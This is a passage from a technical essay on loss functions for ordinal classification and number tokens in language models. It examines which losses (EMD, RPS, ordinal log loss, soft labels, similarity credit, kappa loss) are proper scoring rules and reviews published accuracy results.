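The confusion comes from a formula that Hou and colleagues use to express the EMD through cumulative probabilities, with an exponent that they set to 2. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* that the formula gives an EMD only when the exponent is 1. With an exponent of 2 it gives the Cramér distance, which for a one-hot label on ordered classes is the RPS. So the loss that Hou and colleagues call EMD² is neither an EMD, which would have been improper, nor the square of one.

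*Unimodal-uniform Constrained Wasserstein Training for Medical Diagnosis* (2019) makes the reverse mistake by calling transport with squared distances equivalent to the Cramér distance. If a model confidently grades a severe case as "mild", two grades too low, transport with squared distances gives 4 and the Cramér distance gives 2.

Hou and colleagues' paper also contains the fourth loss. For classes with no known order, they estimate a table of distances $D$ from the network's own features and add this penalty to cross-entropy:

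$$\lambda \sum_i p_i^2\,\bigl(D_{ik}^{\omega} + \mu\bigr).$$

This loss uses $p_i^2$ instead of $p_i$ to speed up training, so it is no longer a transport cost. It fails the gradient check because, at the honest report, its derivative for class $i$ is proportional to $q_i$ times the expected value of the bracket, and those products usually differ between classes.

The direction of the distortion depends on $\mu$. The paper describes $\mu$ as negative, to reward predictions near the correct class, but lists values of 0.5 and 0.25 for the experiments. For the patient whose true distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with distances of 0, 0.5 and 1 and $\omega = 1$, the optimal report is about (0.54, 0.33, 0.13) when $\mu = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.7$. This $\lambda$ keeps the penalty three to four times smaller than the cross-entropy, as in the paper's experiments. With $\mu = -0.5$, the optimal report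 is about (0.64, 0.27, 0.08). The positive $\mu$ therefore overstates the small risk and the negative $\mu$ understates it, but both distort the report far less than the linear loss does.

People often try an "EMD loss" because of Hou and colleagues' results, so it matters which loss produced them. On Adience, a set of 26,000 face photographs in eight age groups, a residual network trained from scratch chose the right group 58.1% of the time with cross-entropy, 61.9% with the RPS and 60.2% with the penalty. For a pretrained VGG network, accuracy was 60.9% with cross-entropy and 59.2% with the RPS. These figures measure the accuracy of predicted labels, and Hou and colleagues didn't check the probabilities.

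*Squared Earth Mover's Distance Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks on Ordered-Classes*, a shorter 2017 workshop paper by Hou, Yu and Samaras, kept only the RPS. The software library dlordinal does the same in its `EMDLoss`, which squares the differences between cumulative probabilities. The documentation correctly describes this loss as the RPS and as a proper scoring rule.

### Why samples mislead the EMD

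The EMD between two distributions is zero only when they are equal, so if training could compare the report with $q$ directly, the honest report would be the only optimal one. But training compares the report with individual samples from $q$, and the average EMD to those samples is not the same as the EMD to $q$, so the honest report may not minimize the loss.

Bellemare and colleagues show this with a yes-or-no event that has a probability of 0.6. Here the EMD is the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) also rejects this loss as improper because it is linear. If the model reports 0.8, lowering the report towards 0.6 reduces the distance to the true probability. But the loss on individual labels has a gradient of −1 for the 60% that are "yes" and +1 for the 40% that are "no". The average gradient is −0.2 whatever the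 report, so training pushes the report all the way to 1.

Under the Cramér distance, the gradient from each label is proportional to the label's distance from the report, so the gradients average to zero at a report of 0.6. The average gradient over samples also equals the gradient of the distance to the true distribution. Bellemare and colleagues prove that this equality holds for any distribution, and that squaring is the only power of the cumulative differences for which it does.

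They tested the difference by training a small network to predict a song's year from 90 features of the recording. The network output a probability for each year from 1922 to 2011. They trained separate versions with cross-entropy, the EMD and the Cramér distance. The Cramér version had the lowest root mean squared error, 8.89 years, which was about the same as the error of a network trained directly on squared error. The EMD version did significantly worse and learned more slowly. As expected, the Cramér version had a slightly higher cross-entropy than the version trained on cross-entropy.

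The experiment is good evidence against training on the EMD, but bias can't fully explain the result. The Cramér network also had a lower average EMD to the observed years than the network trained to minimise it. An honest report can't have a lower expected EMD than the report that minimises it, so the EMD network must have fallen well short of its optimum. The same thing happened with a network trained to predict the pixels of celebrity photographs. Both results fit the weak gradients and plateaus described above.

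Larger batches helped the EMD network somewhat. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that combining similar inputs might reduce the bias, but averaging the losses of separate examples gives the same expected gradient at any batch size. The larger batches seem more likely to have helped by making each step less noisy.

### When each label is a distribution

If every label is the full distribution $q$, the problem disappears, because the loss then compares the report with $q$ itself. Labels made from many people's votes come close. *Learning with a Wasserstein Loss* allows for labels of this kind, and *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a contest in predicting how annotators disagree, used the EMD to score predicted distributions of votes on its ordinal datasets. (An honest report then matches how often raters choose each grade, which may differ from how often each grade is medically correct.)

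With $m$ independent votes per case, the best cumulative probability to report at each boundary is the median of the share of votes below it. For the patient with true distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and four votes, these medians are 0.5 and 1, so the optimal report is (0.5, 0.5, 0). It again gives severe disease zero probability, because four raters will usually all choose something milder. The optimal report includes a 10% risk of severe disease only with at least seven votes, and a 5% risk only with at least fourteen. Four votes is a realistic number. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), which describes an entry to the contest, lists only four annotators for two of the four datasets.

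Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for any fixed distribution, the gradient of the EMD becomes correct as the number of samples per label grows. They also prove that, for any fixed number of samples, there is some distribution for which the gradient is off by at least 0.27, when its correct size is 1. Their proof uses events that are nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to, and the second kind includes rare dangers.

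Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, met the same problem when comparing simulated temperatures with records. They call a distance $k$-proper if honesty is optimal when $k$ observations stand in for the true distribution. Suppose the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. With one observation, a report that puts all its probability on the midpoint has an expected EMD of 1/4, while the honest report has 1/3. In their simulations, a report concentrated on $k$ evenly spaced points still beat the honest one for every $k$ up to 25. The squared version is $k$-proper for every $k$, so a developer with a handful of votes per case can use the RPS however many there are.

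### The quadratic weighted kappa loss

Medical graders often measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. If $O_{ij}$ counts how often prediction $i$ meets label $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the count to expect if someone shuffled the predictions among the cases, then

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. As *Cumulative link models for deep ordinal classification* (2019) explains, kappa isn't continuous when it counts predicted labels, so developers use predicted probabilities instead. They then minimise the fraction or, in the version Kook and colleagues describe, its logarithm. The loss is still in use, for example in *Extreme-value forest fire prediction* (2026), which computes it on each training batch.

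Kappa's numerator averages over cases, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes, but its denominator comes from the overall frequencies of predictions and labels. Because the labels are fixed, though, both are linear in the reported probabilities. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the optimum of such a ratio is also the optimum of a single table of costs, the numerator's costs minus $t^*$ times the denominator's, where $t^*$ is the lowest ratio any model can reach. The combined costs are linear too, so the optimal report is again certainty in one class.

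Which class it is depends on the other patients. Number the grades 1 to 3, and let $m(x)$ be the true mean grade for patients like this one, $\bar m$ the mean over all patients and $\kappa^* = 1 - t^*$ the best achievable kappa. Expanding the squares shows that the winner is the grade nearest to

$$\bar m + \frac{m(x) - \bar m}{\kappa^*}.$$

So the loss stretches each prediction away from the average before rounding it. Vaughn and Justice (2015) found the same factor of $1/\kappa$ for linear regression in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*. According to Beckham and Pal, whose experiment follows, Vaughn and Justice withdrew the paper because of errors, but this step of the algebra is correct.

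The stretch can push uncertain cases to an extreme grade. Suppose 70% of patients have the true distribution (0.9, 0, 0.1) and the other 30% have a flat one. The mean grade is 1.44 and the best achievable kappa is 0.46. The formula gives 0.9 for the first group and 2.65 for the flat cases, so the optimal model is certain that the first group is mild and that every flat case is severe. Honest reports would get a kappa of only 0.23. Transport with squared distances would at least call the flat cases moderate.

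Beckham and Pal (2016), in *A simple squared-error reformulation for ordinal classification*, trained a network on the kappa loss to grade diabetic eye disease on a five-level scale. It achieved a higher kappa than a network trained on cross-entropy, but produced what they call "rather bizarre probability distributions". It gave the correct grade a probability near zero in just over 300 validation cases, compared with just over 200 for the cross-entropy network, and it also gave far more probabilities near one. A loss that pulls predictions towards certainty should produce this pattern in a network that hasn't become fully certain. Kook and colleagues recommend the kappa loss only to people who want a predicted grade and don't need the distribution behind it.

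## Cross-entropy with distances built in

The linear losses of the previous section give weak gradients when a network is confidently wrong. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, so many developers keep its logarithm and add distances. They weight the classes, penalise probability on wrong classes, soften the labels or give partial credit for similar classes. All four changes make the loss improper, but some distort the reported probabilities in ways that can be undone.

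The table gives the optimal report under each loss for the split case, the flat case and the patient from earlier sections.

| Loss | True distribution (0.5, 0, 0.5) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights of 1, 1 and 2 | (0.33, 0, 0.67) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | (0.55, 0.27, 0.18) |
| Ordinal log loss, plain distance | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | (0.58, 0.42, 0) |
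| Ordinal log loss, squared distance | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.17, 0.67, 0.17) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Soft labels that keep 80% on the observed grade | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | (0.51, 0.38, 0.11) |
| Partial credit that halves with each step | honest | (0, 1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2, 0) |

### Class weights

The simplest change multiplies the cross-entropy of each case by a weight for its correct class. As explained earlier, the optimal report is then proportional to $w_k q_k$, where $w_k$ is the weight for class $k$, so anyone who knows the weights can recover $q$.

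Developers often choose the weights to make up for rare classes. In LIMUC, a public dataset of 11,276 colon images with four grades of ulcerative colitis, 54% of the images are graded healthy and 8% severe. If a developer weights each grade by the inverse of its frequency, a network that has learned nothing from the images has the lowest expected loss when it reports 25% for every grade, which is more than three times the actual frequency of severe disease in the dataset.

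Class weights also don't make a loss sensitive to distance, because each weight depends only on the correct answer.

### Ordinal log loss

Two groups published the same distance-aware loss in 2022. Polat, Ergenc and colleagues (2022), in *Class Distance Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss for Ulcerative Colitis Severity Estimation*, designed it for colon images. Castagnos, Mihelich and Dognin (2022), in *A simple log-based loss function for ordinal text classification*, called it ordinal log loss. It penalises the probability on each wrong class according to that class's distance from the correct one:

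$$\ell(p,k) = -\sum_i d_{ik}^{\,\alpha}\,\log(1-p_i).$$

In ordinal log loss, the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the penalty grows with distance. Polat and colleagues give three reports for a healthy patient on a four-grade scale: (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0), (0.6, 0.1, 0.3, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.1, 0.3). Cross-entropy is 0.51 for all three, while ordinal log loss with $\alpha = 1$ is 0.57, 0.82 and 1.28.

Castagnos and colleagues also found that networks trained on the linear loss didn't converge properly, so they derived the formula by replacing $p_i$ in that loss with $-\log(1-p_i)$. This fixes the weak gradient. If a network outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for a severe case, the gradient for the "severe" score is −0.98, almost the same as under cross-entropy.

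The optimal report is still dishonest. Let $c_i = \sum_k q_k d_{ik}^{\,\alpha}$ be the expected cost of class $i$. The expected loss is $-\sum_i c_i \log(1-p_i)$, and its derivative for class $i$ is $c_i/(1-p_i)$. At the optimum this derivative has the same value $\lambda$ for every class that gets some probability, so

$$p_i = 1 - \frac{c_i}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Any class with a cost of $\lambda$ or more gets zero. In the split case with squared distances, the costs are 2, 1 and 2, so $\lambda$ is 2.5 and the optimal report is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The model gives 60% to "moderate", which is never correct.

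The formula turns costs into something that looks like a probability distribution. The class with the lowest expected cost gets the highest reported probability, which is useful to a developer who only needs a label. But the reported probabilities aren't the chances of each grade. For the patient with a 10% risk of severe disease, the costs are 0.5, 0.7 and 1.5 under plain distances, and the optimal report gives "severe" zero probability.

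With two classes, $1-p_i$ for the wrong class is the probability of the correct one, so the loss equals cross-entropy and a two-class test won't reveal the fault. The fault also doesn't appear when only two neighbouring grades are possible. If the true distribution is (0.7, 0.3, 0), the penalties for the first two grades are 0.3 and 0.7, $\lambda$ is 1, and the honest report is optimal for any exponent. The loss distorts the report when the model's uncertainty extends beyond two neighbouring grades, as it does whenever there is a small risk of a much worse grade.

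Raising the exponent increases this distortion. Polat and colleagues tried exponents from 1 to 10, and the best for their three networks were 5, 6 and 7. Suppose a patient is healthy with probability 0.9 and has mild, moderate or severe disease with probabilities 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01. With $\alpha = 5$, an error of three grades is weighted 243 times as heavily as an error of one, and the report that minimizes expected loss is (0.28, 0.72, 0, 0). The 1% risk of severe disease is enough to make "mild" the top prediction, while the reported probability of severe disease falls to zero.

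The exponent also affects whether anyone can recover $q$. With plain distances, the costs determine $q$, so the distortion is reversible as long as every class gets some probability. With squared distances, the cost of grade $i$ is $(i-m)^2 + v$, where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the true grade. The mean and variance determine a distribution over three grades, but not over four or more. On a four-grade scale, the distributions (0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1) have the same mean and variance, and the optimal report for both is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The flat distribution also gives this report.

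Kasa and colleagues' multi-task log loss combines ordinal log loss with ordinary cross-entropy. This helps a good deal because cross-entropy grows without limit as the reported probability of a possible outcome approaches zero. With equal weights and plain distances, the optimal report for the patient is about (0.59, 0.34, 0.07), which keeps most of the 10% risk. The optimal report for the flat case is (0.30, 0.41, 0.30), and for the split case it is still the honest one. With squared distances, however, the optimal report for the split case is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

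### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the single observed answer with a distribution around it. A common formula, from Díaz and Marathe (2019), gives class $i$ a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta|i-k|}$ when the observed answer is $k$. The developer then trains with cross-entropy against that distribution.

Let $S$ be the matrix whose column $k$ is the soft label for answer $k$. Averaging over the possible answers gives an expected loss of $-\sum_i (Sq)_i \log p_i$, so the optimal report is $p = Sq$, the true distribution after the same smoothing. Suppose the soft labels are (0.8, 0.2, 0) for "mild", (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for "moderate" and (0, 0.2, 0.8) for "severe":

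$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The split case then becomes (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Multiplying the report by the inverse of $S$ undoes the smoothing. The middle entry of the report is $p_2 = 0.2 + 0.6\,q_2$, so $q_2 = (p_2 - 0.2)/0.6$, and then $q_1 = (p_1 - 0.1\,q_2)/0.8$. For (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), this gives $q_2 = 0$ and $q_1 = 0.5$, which are the original probabilities.

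Some matrices have no inverse. For example, if the soft labels are (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), the middle one is the average of the other two. The split case, the flat case and certainty in "moderate" then all lead to the report (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), so they can't be told apart from the report. The exponential formula avoids this problem because its matrix is invertible for every positive $\beta$.

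Ordinary label smoothing uses soft labels that ignore distances between classes. It keeps $1-\varepsilon$ of the probability on the observed answer and spreads $\varepsilon$ evenly over all $K$ classes, so the optimal report is $(1-\varepsilon)q_i + \varepsilon/K$. *Leveraging Class Similarity to Improve Deep Neural Network Robustness* (2018) also smooths labels, but spreads $\varepsilon$ over the other classes by similarity. The method requires the similarities to be symmetric and $\varepsilon$ to be below one half. These conditions happen to guarantee that the smoothing matrix has an inverse, since each of its eigenvalues is at least $1-2\varepsilon$.

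The direction of the comparison also matters. Cross-entropy against a soft label averages the logarithms of the report, weighted by the label. *Adaptive Margin Ordinal Loss* (Kandel, 2026) starts from the reverse comparison, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/s_{ik})$, where $s_{ik}$ is the share of class $i$ in the soft label for $k$. The optimal report is then a weighted geometric mean of the soft labels. Kandel's soft labels are bell curves of fixed width, and their geometric mean is another bell curve of the same width, centred on the mean of $q$. The optimal report therefore depends only on the mean of $q$, and it is (0.27, 0.45, 0.27) in both the split and flat cases.

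Kandel multiplies the terms for central classes by a weight that is largest when the correct grade is extreme, to counteract the pull towards the middle. With the settings from Kandel's experiments and three grades, the report becomes (0.36, 0.28, 0.36) in the split case and (0.34, 0.31, 0.34) in the flat case. Neither report favours the middle any more, but they are still hard to tell apart. Kandel acknowledges that the loss isn't strictly proper.

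### Partial credit for similar classes

*SimLoss* (2020) leaves the label alone and changes what counts as a correct prediction. Let $S$ now be a table of similarities, with 1 for a class and itself and smaller numbers for less similar pairs. The loss is

$$\ell(p,k) = -\log \sum_j S_{kj}\,p_j.$$

If no two classes are similar, this loss is ordinary cross-entropy. If neighbouring grades have a similarity of 1/2 and the two ends of the scale have a similarity of 1/4, a model that is certain of "moderate" gets half credit when the case is mild or severe. When all three grades are equally likely, reporting "moderate" with certainty has an expected loss of 0.46, the lowest of any report, while the honest report has an expected loss of 0.49.

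Soft labels and partial credit distort the report in opposite directions. Soft labels spread out the target, so the model learns a report that is too spread out. Partial credit spreads out the report before scoring it, so the optimal report can be too concentrated. In the flat case, the optimal report puts all its probability on "moderate" whenever the similarity between neighbours is at least 1/2 and the similarity between the ends is its square. With a similarity of 1/4 between neighbours, the optimal report is less concentrated, at (0.30, 0.41, 0.30). In the split case, the honest report remains optimal at all these similarities, because probability on "moderate" earns less credit on average than probability divided between the ends.

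Normalising the table doesn't help. *SimLoss* shows that dividing each row by its sum to turn the similarities into probabilities leaves the gradients unchanged. The division adds a term to the loss that depends only on the correct answer.

In *SLACE* (2025), Nachmani, Genossar and colleagues also take logarithms of sums. Their loss adds one logarithm per class, taken of the total probability on all classes at least as close to the correct answer as that class. They prove that moving probability closer to the correct answer always lowers the loss, and infer that the loss is proper. They rely on the definition Kasa and colleagues used, which covers only cases where the answer is certain. Moving probability closer to the correct answer also always lowers the average-distance penalty, which is improper. Without *SLACE*'s additional class weights, the optimal report in the flat case is about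 (0.28, 0.45, 0.28).

### Repairing the similarity loss

The tangent construction can repair partial credit. The honest expected loss under *SimLoss* is

$$H(q) = -\sum_i q_i \log (Sq)_i.$$

Ecologists know this function as a measure of diversity in which similar species count as partly the same. Gallego, Vani and colleagues (2019), in *GAIT*, brought it to machine learning and derived its Bregman divergence. Applying the theorem's formula to $H$, with a symmetric table $S$, gives the loss

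$$\ell(p,k) = 1 - \log (Sp)_k - \sum_j \frac{S_{jk}\,p_j}{(Sp)_j}.$$

The honest report's expected loss stays at 0.49 in the flat case, while the expected loss from reporting certainty in "moderate" rises from 0.46 to 0.80. If no two classes are similar, the formula reduces to cross-entropy. For the patient, changing the honest report to (0.6, 0.38, 0.02) raises the expected loss by 0.012, which is close to the increase under the Brier score and much smaller than the 0.09 increase under cross-entropy.

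The repaired loss is strictly proper only if $H$ is strictly concave, which Gallego and colleagues could not prove in general. They conjecture that $H$ is strictly concave whenever $S$ is positive definite and the similarity between any two classes is at least the product of their similarities to any third class. Their numerical experiments support the conjecture.

For ordered grades whose similarity shrinks by a constant factor with each step, a short calculation settles the matter. Let $M$ be the inverse of $S$, let $w_j$ be the sum of its column $j$, and let $u = Sp$. If the report moves in a direction $x$, and $z_i = (Sx)_i/u_i$, the second derivative of $H$ is

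$$-\sum_j w_j u_j z_j^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} M_{ij}\,u_j\,(z_i - z_j)^2.$$

When similarity halves with each step on a three-grade scale, the inverse is

$$M = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 & 0 \\ -2 & 5 & -2 \\ 0 & -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The inverse has column sums of 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3, and no positive entries off the diagonal. The second derivative is therefore negative in every direction, so $H$ is strictly concave and the loss is strictly proper. The signs are the same for any number of grades and any factor between 0 and 1. A developer with another similarity table can invert it and check that the column sums are positive and that no entry off the diagonal is positive. If a table fails this check, the loss may still be strictly proper, but the guarantee then depends on the conjecture.

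### Accuracy gains in text classification

Models trained with the improper losses in this section have predicted labels well in experiments. Castagnos and colleagues trained BERT-tiny, a very small language model, on four datasets: star ratings from Yelp and Amazon, sentiment in film reviews (SST-5), and pairs of sentences that agree, are unrelated or contradict each other (SNLI). They ran each setting five times and picked the best of five learning rates. On Amazon reviews, the mean squared error of the predicted rating fell from 0.897 with cross-entropy to 0.787 with ordinal log loss with an exponent of 1.5. The share of predictions within one star rose from 90.9% to 92.5%.

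Castagnos and colleagues conclude that their ordinal log loss did better on every metric, but it did not do better on mean absolute error. On Yelp, the error was 0.529 with cross-entropy and between 0.530 and 0.536 with ordinal log loss. Averaged over the four datasets, soft labels with $\beta = 4$ ranked best on this metric. These labels put at least 96% of their probability on the observed answer, so the most successful soft labels were nearly one-hot.

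Kasa and colleagues repeated the comparison on three of the datasets and added BERT-base, a model about eight times the size of their TinyBERT. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted labels, averaged over five runs. (RPS is the loss they call "EMD".)

| Loss | SST-5, TinyBERT | SST-5, BERT-base | Amazon, TinyBERT | Amazon, BERT-base | SNLI, TinyBERT | SNLI, BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
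| Cross-entropy | 1.197 | 0.761 | 0.904 | 0.675 | 0.264 | 0.152 |
| Soft labels | 1.152 | 0.761 | 0.904 | 0.681 | 0.257 | 0.160 |
| RPS | 1.125 | 0.770 | 0.885 | 0.652 | 0.250 | 0.154 |
| Ordinal log loss | 1.055 | 0.735 | 0.788 | 0.622 | 0.250 | 0.143 |
| Multi-task log loss | 1.125 | 0.757 | 0.819 | 0.634 | 0.257 | 0.149 |

Ordinal log loss has the lowest error in every column, tied once with the RPS, but it is weaker at predicting the exact label. The F1 score, which counts only exact matches, fell from 0.821 to 0.803 on SNLI with TinyBERT and from 0.484 to 0.456 on SST-5 with BERT-base. This drop is expected because the top class in the optimal report is the one with the lowest expected cost, not the most probable one. Multi-task log loss avoided the trade-off, scoring slightly higher than cross-entropy on F1 in all six comparisons.

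The comparison is unfair to cross-entropy in one respect, because Kasa and colleagues took the most probable class as each model's prediction. If a model's probabilities are honest, they can also be used to calculate the expected penalty for predicting each class and choose the class with the lowest. That might have closed part of the gap without changing the training loss.

Kasa and colleagues conclude that the choice of loss matters little for large models but a good deal for small ones that have to respond quickly. They also fine-tuned Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to write the label as a word, using ordinary next-token training. Its squared error on Amazon reviews was 0.509, below the 0.622 that BERT-base reached with ordinal log loss.

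*Improving Readability Assessment with Ordinal Log-Loss* (Lim and Lee, 2024) tested several distance-aware losses on grading how hard texts are to read. On most of the datasets, ordinal log loss put significantly more predictions within one level of the correct grade than cross-entropy did.

### Accuracy gains on images and tables

Polat and colleagues tested the loss on LIMUC. They set aside 15% of the images, keeping each patient's images together, and trained each of three image networks ten times on different portions of the rest. Quadratic weighted kappa rose from about 0.83 with cross-entropy to between 0.857 and 0.868 with this loss, and accuracy rose by about two to three percentage points.

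A rise in accuracy is surprising for exponents of 5 to 7, because they can make "mild" the best prediction for a patient who is probably healthy. One possible explanation is that most of the images involve a choice between two neighbouring grades, where the optimal report is honest. The networks may also have fitted their training labels so closely that they treated each case as certain, and under certainty every loss in this group except soft labels and Kandel's is harmless.

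In *Class Distance Weighted Cross Entropy Loss for Classification of Disease Severity*, Polat, Çağlar and Temizel (2024) found that a simpler method, training networks to output a single number using squared error, performed almost as well as the distance-weighted loss. With ResNet18, one of the three image networks, the simpler method reached a kappa of 0.854, against 0.857, a difference well within the variation between runs. The gap was wider for the other two networks, at 0.016 and 0.012.

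Kandel (2026) compares four losses on three public datasets and one synthetic one, using small networks and five runs each. On abalone, where the task is to predict a shellfish's age group from its measurements, kappa was 0.693 for cross-entropy, 0.717 for soft labels, 0.731 for ordinal log loss and 0.735 for Kandel's loss. On white wine ratings, soft labels scored higher than ordinal log loss, 0.577 to 0.568, and Kandel's loss scored 0.594.

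Kandel also measures how often a network predicts the central class when the correct one is near either end. On white wine the rate was 33% for cross-entropy and 14% for Kandel's loss. Kandel attributes the high rate to the central class having the lowest expected distance, but cross-entropy doesn't depend on distance. A network trained with it predicts the central class when it gives that class the highest probability, which will happen often if most wines get middling grades and the measurements are weak predictors of quality. An honest model can therefore have a high rate, and a low rate is not evidence of honesty.

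### Why a distorted loss can still help

An improper loss can improve predictions by making a network less sensitive to chance features of a small training set. *Unimodality-Promoting Regularized Learning for Ordinal Regression* (Yamasaki, 2026) studied this trade-off for penalties added to cross-entropy to encourage a single peak. The usual version penalises a report whenever its probabilities rise with distance from the observed label. In Yamasaki's example, the true distribution is (0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0), which already has a single peak. The expected penalty is 0.16 for the honest report, 0.08 for the flatter (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) and zero for a uniform one, so the penalty encourages flatter reports as well as single-peaked ones.

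Yamasaki designed a stricter penalty that is zero for any report with a single peak, although it would still distort the split case. Tests on 21 datasets compared both penalties with plain cross-entropy, using 25 to 800 training examples and 100 random splits. With 25 examples, the usual penalty gave the best probabilities overall, as measured by cross-entropy on new cases. With 50 or more, the stricter penalty did. With 400 or 800 examples, networks trained without either penalty made the fewest classification errors.

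Kasa and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they trained BERT-base on all the Amazon reviews, the squared error was 0.04 lower with multi-task log loss than with cross-entropy. With a tenth of the reviews, the difference was 0.13. The advantage also grew on the other two datasets, though the SST-5 results varied widely between runs.

A developer with few labels may therefore have good reason to accept some distortion. But Yamasaki evaluated the quality of the probabilities, while the studies that recommend ordinal log loss mostly evaluated predicted labels. Kasa and colleagues left calibration methods out of their study, and Kandel left calibration to future work.

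## Number tokens in language models

Language models meet the same problem whenever they write a number. A model writes 237 as a series of tokens, in the simplest case "2", "3" and "7", and computes a new distribution over its vocabulary before each one. The probability of the whole number is the product

$$p(237) = p(2)\,p(3 \mid 2)\,p(7 \mid 23).$$

If these three probabilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the model gives 237 a probability of 12%. (Some tokenizers, including LLaMA-3's, store common multi-digit numbers such as 123 as a single token.)

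In training, the model predicts each digit after seeing the correct earlier ones. Cross-entropy ignores distance here too, so when the correct digit is 5, a 4 and a 9 count as equally wrong.

The model still has an incentive to report honest uncertainty. The losses for the digits add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole number, and *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) notes that this sum is strictly proper. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) also concludes that cross-entropy on digits is a valid way to train a model to predict quantities. Researchers add distances to the loss to get fewer and smaller errors from limited training. The table gives the verdict on each penalty they have proposed, and the rest of the section explains the verdicts.

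| Penalty | Alone | Added to cross-entropy | Effect on an uncertain digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number token loss, Wasserstein form | improper | improper | pulls towards the median digit |
| Number token loss, squared-error form | proper, not strictly | strictly proper | none |
| DIST² | improper | improper | spreads to nearby digits |
| Numerical token integrity loss | improper | improper | pulls towards the median digit, most strongly at the front |
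| Digit entropy loss | improper | improper | usually sharpens |
| Smooth MMD | strictly proper | strictly proper | none |

### Cross-entropy plus expected distance

The number token loss of Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, comes in two forms. If $y$ is the correct digit and $p_j$ the probability of digit $j$, the Wasserstein form is

$$-\log p_y + \lambda \sum_j p_j\,|j-y|,$$

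with $\lambda = 0.3$ by default. The second term is the linear loss from earlier, so by itself it rewards certainty in the median digit. Cross-entropy prevents that collapse but doesn't restore honesty.

To find the optimal report, let $c_k$ be the expected distance from digit $k$ to the correct one. The expected loss is $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k + \lambda \sum_k p_k c_k$, and its derivative for digit $k$ is $-q_k/p_k + \lambda c_k$. At the optimum this has the same value, $-\mu$, for every digit with some probability, so

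$$p_k = \frac{q_k}{\mu + \lambda c_k},$$

where $\mu$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the flat case the expected distances are 1, 2/3 and 1, and with $\lambda = 1$ the optimal report is about (0.29, 0.41, 0.29). In the split case all three distances are 1, so every probability is divided by the same number and the honest report stays optimal.

A model that knows nothing about a digit should give each of the ten possible values a probability of 10%. At the default $\lambda$, however, the report that minimizes its expected loss ranges from 7% for 0 and 9 to 12.5% for 4 and 5. Anyone who knows $\lambda$ can recover the model's actual probabilities $q$ from its report, because for a given report the equations $q_k = p_k(\mu + \lambda c_k)$ are linear in $q$ and have only one solution that sums to one.

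The squared-error form replaces the expected distance with $(y - \sum_j p_j\,j)^2$, the squared error of the report's mean. Zausinger and colleagues like it less because it has no unique minimum. If the correct digit is 4 and the model puts half its probability on 0 and half on 8, the penalty is zero.

For anyone who needs honest probabilities, the preference should be the other way round. The squared error of the mean is proper, though not strictly, so the honest report minimises both it and cross-entropy, and the sum is strictly proper. (This doesn't extend to a third variant, which uses the absolute error of the mean. That penalty is lowest when the report's mean equals the median of $q$, which an honest report of a lopsided distribution doesn't satisfy.)

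The squared-error form also gives most of the gain in accuracy. Zausinger and colleagues trained a 220-million-parameter version of the language model T5 on 26 million generated maths questions. On new questions of the same kinds, it got 64% exactly right with cross-entropy, 72% with the squared-error form and 75% with the Wasserstein form. On harder kinds of question, the figures were 37%, 43% and 43%.

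Most of these tests use problems with one correct answer, where the distortion matters least. One task, predicting how funny readers had found a joke, did involve real uncertainty. With the Wasserstein form and $\lambda = 2$, the root mean squared error fell from 2.01 to 1.81, but the share of exactly correct ratings stayed at 30%. One would expect this if the model had moved its uncertain predictions towards the middle of the scale without learning much more about jokes.

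### Soft targets for digits

DIST², from Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models*, adds soft labels to cross-entropy. The target for digit $j$ is $t_j \propto e^{-d(j,y)/\tau}$, and the loss is

$$-\log p_y + \alpha \sum_j t_j \log\frac{t_j}{p_j},$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$. With squared distances and $\tau = 1$, the target for a 5 puts 56% on 5 and 21% on each of 4 and 6.

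If $S$ is the matrix of soft labels, a model with beliefs $q$ minimizes its expected loss by reporting $(q + \alpha S q)/(1+\alpha)$. A model certain that a digit is 5 therefore gives 5 a probability of 96%. The loss smooths every digit this way, so the shortfall grows with the length of the number. A model certain that the answer is 555 gives it only 89%, and gives about 4% to numbers that start with 4 or 6, which are roughly 100 away. When $\alpha$ is below 1, $q$ can be recovered from the report because the matrix that maps one to the other is always invertible.

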